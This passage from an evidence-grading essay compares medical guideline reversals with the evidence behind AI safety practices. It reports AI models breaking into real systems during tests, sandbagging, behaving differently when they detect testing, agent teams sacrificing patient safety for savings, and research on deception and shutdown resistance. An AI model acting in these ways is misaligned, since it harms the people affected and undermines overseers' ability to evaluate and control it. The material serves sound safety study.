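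Nor does keeping a recommendation prove it right. If nobody runs a trial, nothing is likely to overturn the advice, however bad it is. Suppose two guidelines each contain 100 recommendations based on opinion, and in each of them 30 are wrong. Trials test 10 recommendations from guideline X and 50 from guideline Y, and the panels delete every one that fails:

| | Guideline X | Guideline Y |
|---|---|---|
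| Tested | 10 | 50 |
| Found wrong and deleted | 3 | 15 |
| Kept | 97 | 85 |
| Wrong advice among those kept | 27 (28%) | 15 (18%) |

Guideline X is now the worse guide, although it looks more reliable because 97 percent of its advice survived. Advice to limit fluids in heart failure lasted for decades in the same way. Survival is stronger evidence for advice backed by several trials, because later researchers usually have a clear result to check and companies have reason to test rival drugs against the recommended treatment.

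### Why 396 reversals don't give an error rate

In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched trials rather than guidelines for what they call medical reversals, where a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. They covered JAMA and The Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017.

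One review covered 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested something new and 1,229 tested an established practice with positive or inconclusive results. The other 415 tested an established practice with negative results, making them possible reversals. Later systematic reviews contradicted 19 of them, leaving 396. Heart and blood vessel disease accounted for 80, more than any other field.

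Official bodies had backed some of these practices. National stroke guidelines recommended tight thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who didn't had a clot, and complications were four times as common with the stockings. US and British obstetric colleges supported prompt delivery for women whose waters broke from the 34th week of pregnancy, mainly to protect the baby from infection. A trial found no significant difference in infection between prompt delivery and waiting, and babies delivered promptly had more trouble breathing.

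The 396 reversals make up 13 percent of all the trials, or 24 percent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. The share of all established practices that don't work may be lower, because researchers usually test practices they have some reason to doubt rather than a random sample. Ethics committees also expect real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Leading journals then choose which trials to publish, and overturning a long-standing practice is more newsworthy than confirming it.

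An invented example shows how far these two filters could distort the rate. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices and 100 of them are useless. Researchers test 100 practices that look doubtful and find that 40 are useless. The leading journals publish 30 of the 40 failures and 20 of the 60 successes. A reader who counts the published trials will see a failure rate of 60 percent, though only 10 percent of established practices are useless.

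A count in cancer medicine is consistent with this. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 percent, about half the rate in the three general journals. Specialist journals may be more willing to publish trials that confirm current practice, but cancer treatments may also differ from the rest of medicine.

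Selection can also make the error rate look too low. Some practices escape testing because everyone believes in them or because nobody would profit from the answer, and a useless one could stay in use indefinitely. Only 9 percent of the trials behind the 396 reversals had purely commercial funding, while 64 percent had no industry money. Where public funders have little to spend, bad advice may go undiscovered. Readers therefore can't tell from the count whether the true error rate is lower or higher than 24 percent.

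The list also includes some weak cases. One trial invited women to have yearly mammograms from about age 40, and after nearly 11 years 17 percent fewer of them had died of breast cancer than in the comparison group. The plausible range ran from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal, although the trial didn't rule out a benefit. Another reversal, of a sleeping pill for older adults, came from a trial with 16 patients on the pill and 12 on placebo.

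Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53 percent). Reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and the remaining 78 had no review. Not all of the confirmed reversals count against expert opinion, because a practice can become established through advertising or an earlier trial that seemed to support it, without any guideline panel recommending it.

### When expert advice deserves trust

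Without a usable error rate for expert advice, doctors have to consider what kind of judgment the experts are making. Experience is a good guide to large, quick effects, such as whether a painkiller works within the hour, but doctors can't use it to detect effects as small as those of most heart drugs.

By the review's figures, an anesthetist who gave beta-blockers to 200 patients a year would prevent about three heart attacks and cause about one death each year. The anesthetist could not tell which death the drug had caused, but would see fewer heart attacks, which the drug was supposed to prevent. An honest specialist with no financial tie to the drug's maker could therefore become more confident every year while doing harm. Asking more specialists would not help much if they had all learned from the same kind of experience.

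Advice also deserves less trust when it rests on reasoning about how the body works and nobody has tested whether the treatment helps patients. The extra heartbeats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them, so an expert could have been right about both facts and still recommended a treatment that killed people. Doctors' strong belief in a treatment adds little reason to trust it. When researchers tested treatments whose benefit doctors had likened to that of a parachute, most did not clearly help.

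Mistaken advice also does more damage when it is worded firmly or tied to a target. The ESC said only that a fluid limit "may be considered" in severe heart failure, so doctors could drop it when a patient was miserable with thirst. US hospitals had less freedom with beta-blockers once their use became a measure of quality.

None of this justifies treating untested advice as false. A doctor who rejects a panel's opinion usually has to rely on another opinion, often a less informed one. The ban on flecainide for patients unlike those in CAST shows that distrust of a treatment, like enthusiasm for it, can go beyond the evidence.

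Experts were also among the first to see the problems. Safety reports raised concerns about flecainide before CAST began, and European specialists had cut back their advice on fluids before the FRESH-UP results came out. Such doubts are useful to doctors but easy to miss in a guideline that includes only what the panel agreed on.

For some patients, opinion is still the best guidance available. A person with severe heart failure and very low blood sodium would not have qualified for FRESH-UP. According to *Nutritional and Nutraceutical Support to the Failing Myocardium*, a small pilot study suggests that drinking less might improve such patients' quality of life. Their doctors have good reason to suggest limiting fluids, and equally good reason to lift the limit if the patients feel no better.

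## What evidence stands behind AI safety recommendations

Unlike medical panels, the people who write AI safety recommendations don't publish an evidence grade with each one, so comparing the two fields requires looking for the evidence and assigning the grades. On the scale that US cardiologists use, eight common AI safety recommendations all rate level C.

Most of this advice concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security measures that companies can adopt to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape expectations outside Europe. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the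 research by experts from many countries.

The review makes no policy recommendations, but it covers much the same practices and what researchers know about them. It concludes that evidence that they work in the real world "remains limited". A November 2025 update to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had reached a similar view.

### Eight practices and their grades

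The grades below are this reference's own illustration, and no official body has endorsed them. The question for each practice is whether developers who follow it cause less harm than they otherwise would. The rule adapts the American heart societies' levels:

- Level A needs several good randomized trials or controlled experiments that measured this harm, or something close to it, in real use.
- Level B needs one such trial, or good observational studies.
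- C-LD (limited data) needs at least one relevant experiment, trial or documented case, however indirect.
- C-EO (expert opinion) means that the support consists of reasoning and expert agreement.

| Practice | Best support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | A randomized trial and other studies of how well test scores predict real use | C-LD |
| Outside audits | Cases in which an outside review led to corrections | C-LD |
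| Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its flaws | Studies of what red teams find and miss | C-LD |
| Incident reporting | Expert agreement | C-EO |
| Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Reasoning about what a thief could do | C-EO |
| Staged release, to a few users at first | Reasoning about what a developer can still fix | C-EO |
| Naming a person responsible for safety | Experiments on teams of AI agents | C-LD |
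| Written safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough | Cases in which reviewers found gaps in the argument | C-LD |

These eight practices were not randomly sampled but are well-known ones, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the field. A fuller search for studies could also move some of them from C-EO to C-LD. A level describes the quality of the evidence, not whether it supports the practice, and some of the studies behind the C-LD grades reported unfavorable results.

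Securing model weights is probably the easiest of the eight to justify without a study. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. Few people would ask for a trial of this, just as few would ask for a trial of estimating a patient's risks before valve surgery. But evidence would help developers decide how much to spend on security and which thieves to guard against.

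The argument for staged release is that a developer can respond to a problem in more ways while only a few people have the model. Nobody seems to have compared the harm from models released in stages with the harm from models released all at once. Such a comparison would be confounded, because developers probably take the most care with the models that worry them most, so staged release could look harmful even if it helps.

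Incident reporting may be most useful for what it reveals about the other practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason it is hard to tell how well current practices work. If more companies reported incidents, researchers could begin to grade the other practices in the table properly, but the reporting might take years to reduce harm.

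Red-teaming has more research behind it. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, which a fixed test can't do. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Researchers have questioned whether the results are reliable or reproducible. A team may find nothing because it had too little time or access, so failing to find problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

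### Putting someone in charge of safety

Companies that sign the EU code agree to define and document who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organization, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The closest experimental evidence on this practice comes from teams of AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves.

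In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of AIs write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The teams received 400 patient records to build the program with, and the researchers tested it on another 100.

The team had two goals: to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95 percent of cases, a program had to treat at least 27 patients. Treating only those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

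Teams of agents tended to choose savings more often than a single agent did on the same task. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the average gains across the five models, compared with the original team:

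| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 points |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| The manager writes a safety document | 15.2 points |
| One coder becomes safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points |

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Coder agents with one small module often never ran the whole program, so they never saw the patients it missed. In teams with a safety lead, agents were more likely to test the whole program, notice missed cases and try to fix them. These three behaviors statistically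 account for 76 percent of the lead's benefit.

These experiments test cause and effect better than most of the evidence for level C advice in medicine. The researchers decided which teams got a lead and ran each setup about 30 times with each model, so confounding is not a concern. But a lead alone worked inconsistently with two of the five models. It also helped inconsistently in a second task, where teams built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, though teams with both a lead and a safety document did better. The experiments used only Anthropic's models. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and an Anthropic fellowship program supported the study, so the usual caution about company-funded trials applies.

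More importantly, the result may not apply to a company run by people. The safety lead in the experiment could change any file written by another agent, whereas a human safety officer may have no power to stop a release and may worry about annoying the chief executive. If the experiment supports any recommendation for companies, it supports giving someone real authority over safety rather than only a title.

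Under GRADE, the same experiment can be fairly good evidence for one recommendation and very poor evidence for another. For advice on how to organize a team of these agents for similar work, a rater might lower the certainty from high to moderate because the results are uneven. For advice on how to organize a company, the same rater would probably lower it two more levels, to very low, because the evidence is so indirect.

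### A randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory

Before releasing a model, many developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example with biology. They often give the model exam-like questions, and the best models now outscore experts on some of these tests. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner using the model could do the work in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for a more dangerous procedure. The people judging whether a task had succeeded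 didn't know which group a participant was in.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and 5 in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. On one of the easier tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

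These results suggest that a model's test scores were a poor guide to how much it helped a beginner in the laboratory, though it would be wrong to conclude that AI gave no help. The participants' own impressions weren't a good guide either. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had 57 beginners work on biology problems entirely at a computer. Studies like this are easier to run, but they are a less direct measure of what people can do with real equipment.

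The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more examples of test scores that failed to predict what happened in use. In one study, models that researchers adjusted to sound warmer made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models have also performed below their ability in tests.

None of this means that developers should stop testing. Test results do affect what companies do. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their danger thresholds, so they added safeguards as a precaution. But nobody has measured whether those safeguards prevented any harm. Without that evidence, the US Preventive Services Task Force would probably give this practice an I statement, its rating for insufficient evidence.

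### Outside reviews and written safety cases

A written safety case gives outsiders an argument to check. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, one of which is that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Critics can challenge the claims one at a time, which is hard to do when a company says only that its model is safe.

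METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the pilot, and both the review and Anthropic's report went through several revisions. In its next report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to change the public version.

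Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives another reason to think outside reviews are useful. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while collecting material to share with METR.

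These examples are why audits and safety cases are rated C-LD rather than C-EO. They show that outsiders can find weak arguments and that preparing for a review can lead a company to look harder at its own records. But they aren't evidence that reviews prevent harm, and Anthropic might have found the fourth incident without one. All of the examples come from one developer, and most come from one reviewer.

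#### What METR's judgment is based on

Much of what people know about the safety of the leading models comes from expert judgment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a good example. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

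Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

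If current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one so far is little evidence that safety practices work. A weak model would have done little damage with or without an audit, so a developer can't cite its good record as evidence that its safeguards work. Similarly, if doctors give a heart drug mostly to fit patients, the good results may be due to the patients' fitness. The safety record will become more informative as models become more capable, but failures will also become more serious.

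Experts can also read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data, so the disagreement was not simply due to a lack of access.

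Readers often can't judge such a disagreement. Alongside that review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Outside scientists who doubt METR's conclusion therefore can't see much of the evidence for it, whereas doctors can usually look up the trials that a heart guideline cites.

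That makes the reviewers' independence more important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a critical blog post (Gyges, 2026), argues that METR isn't independent enough to check the company. It cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. These are reasonable worries, and an accountant with similar ties might not be allowed to do an audit. However, METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. The EU code also asks for independent outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is already proven comparably safe or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

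In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outside scientists should be able to judge the hard scientific questions themselves and have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. Publishing the evidence would also let competitors copy methods that work and show which evaluators do good work. The proposal resembles the proposal to record medical experts' observations separately from their conclusions. Cotra also warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors often have little to verify at present.

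### Surveys of experts

When studies are lacking, researchers can at least survey many experts rather than ask a few reviewers. An early example is a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues on best practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. It predates the EU code and the risk reports described above, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

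A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked experts whether particular measures would effectively reduce several kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would, and 70 to 91 percent agreed that incident reporting combined with sharing information about security threats would. Ninety-eight percent thought the audits were technically feasible.

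This support is broad, but it might not have been enough for a US heart panel. At the low end of their ranges, both practices would miss the panel's ordinary 75 percent threshold, and the panel requires near-unanimity for recommendations based on expert opinion. The comparison is a little unfair, since panel members discuss the evidence before they vote and can reword a recommendation until most of them accept it.

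Survey results also depend on the question asked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which methods are most promising for each. It predicts that the answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority. This could be true even though most experts approve of audits, because people can approve of many measures individually and still disagree about which matters most. A company with a limited safety budget needs to know which measures to prioritize.

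Some surveys measure only whether experts think AI risk deserves attention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time. These views don't show that any particular safety practice would help.

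Asking more experts also doesn't help much if none of them has been able to learn from results. No expert has seen an audit prevent an AI catastrophe, or seen a catastrophe happen because there was no audit. Their experience is more useful on questions they can test quickly, such as whether a model still gives dangerous instructions after a change to its training.

### Cheap experiments and rare disasters

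AI researchers have a large advantage over medical researchers because experiments on models are easy to run. For the sepsis task alone, Srinivasan and colleagues compared 15 ways of organizing the work, testing each about 30 times on each of five models, for a total of roughly 2,250 runs. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions, which would have added up to nearly 24,000 hours of work if everyone had attended every session.

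The difficulty is that these experiments don't measure what matters most. In GRADE's terms, both studies are indirect evidence in several ways:

| | AI teams | Laboratory trial | What safety advice is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | AI agents | Mostly undergraduates | Companies, and people who intend harm |
| Models | Five Claude models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Current and future models |
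| Outcome | Sepsis cases missed in a data set | Laboratory tasks completed | Serious harm in the world |

The outcome is the hardest of these to fix. Suppose a model causes a disaster in one of every 100,000 long tasks and a safeguard halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4.7 million runs with the safeguard and another 4.7 million without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The test would also have to be realistic enough for the disaster to occur but safe enough that nobody gets hurt.

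So researchers measure something more common that they hope is related to the disaster. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing deaths. Similarly, a safeguard could improve a model's score on a safety test without making the model safer, for instance if the developer had trained the model to do well on that kind of test. Cotra notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened.

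Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how rare serious incidents can be. After finding the fourth one, the company scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. If each incident took up a single record, a random sample of 10,000 records would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The risk under those conditions was much higher than the average, and a developer who knew only the average would have greatly underestimated it.

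Another problem is that models change faster than patients do. The results of a good heart trial can stay useful for decades because hearts stay much the same. Tests of AI models are more like the covid-19 antibody trials, which the omicron variant made out of date. Of the five models tested, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task. Someone who had tested it on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, and a new model could be different again.

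AI models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. Nobody has a reliable way to correct for this, whereas doctors can correct for the difference between blood pressure readings in research centers and ordinary clinics because they know roughly how large it is.

Because runs cost little, researchers can partly make up for this by repeating an experiment on each new model. Repeating experiments works well for advice about the models themselves, such as how to organize a team of agents, because the agents tested are similar to those the advice covers. It works much less well for advice about companies, which includes most of the eight practices.

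Researchers can't rerun a company's history under different safety practices, and there are few companies to compare. It is also too early to compare results before and after the EU code. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement of the law behind the code was due to begin only in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Researchers would learn little even from a randomized trial of AI developers. Suppose 26 developers took part and 13 of them, chosen at random, had outside audits. Suppose also that audits cut a developer's chance of causing a disaster each year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters would be about 1.3 in the group without audits and 0.65 in the group with them. Researchers could not distinguish so small a difference from chance, even though audits had halved the risk.

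## Whether AI safety guidance should wait for better evidence

AI safety advice doesn't need to wait for better evidence if it imposes little burden and helps produce that evidence. Burdensome restrictions are harder to justify on judgment alone, and much of the argument about waiting is about them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or even do harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

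The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. For example, Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence of harm from AI-generated media robust. For dangers that future models may pose, researchers have only modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence will eventually arrive. A heart panel that holds back advice on a new drug can often expect trial results within a few years. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that could help AI models escape human control, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. They warn that realistic evidence on the most dangerous traits may be impossible to get, because responsible researchers can't recreate the conditions in which those traits would do real damage.

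### The case for a high bar

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI models. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or create weapons.

Other critics think nobody can estimate such risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate an estimate. They advise governments not to act on speculative estimates. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood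 AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects all these statements to argue against them. The statements date from 2024, and developers have since released models without being able to rule out that the models might help beginners make biological weapons. But failing to rule out a danger is different from observing harm, so the critics could still make their main point today.

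Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position in a 2024 article. They wrote that if policymakers "pursue highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". In 2025 an enlarged version of the group proposed what governments could do in the meantime:

- encourage companies to test models before release, with outside help
- require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices
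- monitor harm after release
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from legal action
- strengthen defenses that are useful with or without AI, such as checks by sellers of biological materials

The group also wants governments to decide in advance how they will respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

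### How a high bar can serve delay

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it alone will neglect some dangers. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms less when they are hard to measure, and there is no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened.

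A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every launch had a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still be a 39 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to be wary of the motives behind such calls, but it doesn't show that the AI skeptics are wrong. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harm that researchers had already documented, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes is thin.

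The complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The 2025 proposals do list the group's industry roles.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their models, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, such as requirements to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures and, by their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February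 2025 and the United States had one.

Developers might object that the paperwork is a burden, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. Their reply answers the objection about stricter rules well. The objection about burden deserves more attention, because a process rule can waste effort or give false reassurance, as when a US measure of hospital quality rewarded giving beta-blockers around surgery.

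The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want testing before release, more disclosure and better reporting of harm. They differ mainly over how much the law should require now. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Four medical practices applied to one recommendation

Medical panels have ways of giving advice without hiding how weak the evidence is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. This is how four medical practices might change that advice:

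| Practice | What the code could add or say instead |
|---|---|
| Label opinion as opinion | "Support: expert judgment and a few cases in which outside reviews led to corrections. No study has measured harm prevented." |
| Grade strength separately | "Strong recommendation despite weak evidence, because the cost is small compared with the possible harm." |
| Decline to recommend | "The evidence is insufficient to tell whether outside evaluation prevents harm." |
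| Turn the gap into a research question | "Do outside evaluators find serious flaws that a company's own staff miss?" |

Labels would be easy to add, and researchers have begun to build the tools for them. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) cites GRADE as an example of a more mature way to judge evidence. He notes that the *International AI Safety Report* relies on its writers' own judgment to select good sources. He also recommends the methods of the UN's climate panel, which defines its terms for uncertainty by stated probabilities and can publish dissent. US heart panels publish no minority reports, so AI panels could improve on them by publishing dissent.

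Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a scoring system for safety research. In a pilot with ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person scored the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Even so, the label "not independently checked" would probably apply to most of this research.

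The main drawback of labeling a rule "expert judgment" is political, because a company that dislikes the rule can quote the label as a reason to ignore it. Labels can also fail to restrain the panel that writes the rules, since US heart panels gave strong advice more often when they had only expert opinion than when they had weak studies.

Grading the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence would let a panel answer such a company. Andrews and colleagues explain that under GRADE, strength also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, on what people value and on cost. They want panels to state these trade-offs in numbers where possible. One panel on blood thinners assumed that patients would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious bleeds. An AI panel could similarly state how many weeks of delay it would accept for a given reduction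 in risk. Readers could then dispute that number instead of arguing about whether the panel is for or against AI.

However, panels can misuse the strong grade for recommendations. WHO panel members admitted using it to win attention and funding, and AI experts who fear a catastrophe would be tempted to do the same.

Bengio and colleagues already decline to make any policy recommendations, which probably helps their report keep the trust of its advisers, who come from more than 30 countries and organizations. But this is less informative than an I statement from the US Preventive Services Task Force. Doctors learn something from an I because other services get an A or a B, while readers of the AI report can't see which practices Bengio and colleagues would put first.

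Declining to make a recommendation also has different effects in the two fields. When the Task Force declines to recommend a screening test, a healthy person often goes without it, whereas a company can release its model without a precaution that an AI panel has declined to recommend. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes one way to reverse this, the precautionary principle, which would put the burden of proof on those who promote a technology. Companies would then have to show that a model is worth the risk, and a lack of evidence would count against release.

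Turning gaps into research questions has the fewest drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues already list evidence gaps for each topic, much as the US National Institutes of Health does for I statements. To answer the question about outside evaluators, researchers could plant known flaws in test models and count how many each team finds. This would test one step in how evaluations might prevent disasters, but it wouldn't show that they do.

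Researchers could also test precautions before they have proof of harm. The University of Cambridge describes a proposal for "minimum viable evidence", in which policymakers and researchers adjust how much evidence of harm they require before they start testing remedies. Panels of affected people or members of the public could set this threshold, as could quick expert "science courts".

A list of research questions can become an excuse to wait. Casper and colleagues criticize the 2024 article for setting milestones so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had met them. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, which arguably already existed. Each research question should therefore come with a deadline, a funder and a statement of what the panel will do if the question is still unanswered by then.

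### Whether GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm applies

GRADE allows strong advice on weak evidence in five situations. The exception for a possible catastrophic harm is narrow, although it might seem to suit AI well. According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, it supports advice against a treatment that might do terrible harm, or in favor of a safer or cheaper alternative. A panel using the exception should also expect little regret if later evidence showed that its advice was wrong.

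Medicine has little experience with this exception. Chong and colleagues found that none of the strong recommendations with weak evidence in eight Irish guidelines were based on it.

The closest AI equivalent would be "do not release this model". A panel would first need some evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe, although GRADE accepts evidence of low or very low certainty. Uuk and colleagues looked for such evidence on eight traits that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated how well each study measured the trait, how much of it the study covered and whether the results would carry over to real use. They also estimated how stricter or more generous raters would have judged the same studies:

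| Verdict on the trait | Strict raters | Uuk and colleagues | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weakly plausible | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Speculative | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakly implausible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highly implausible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

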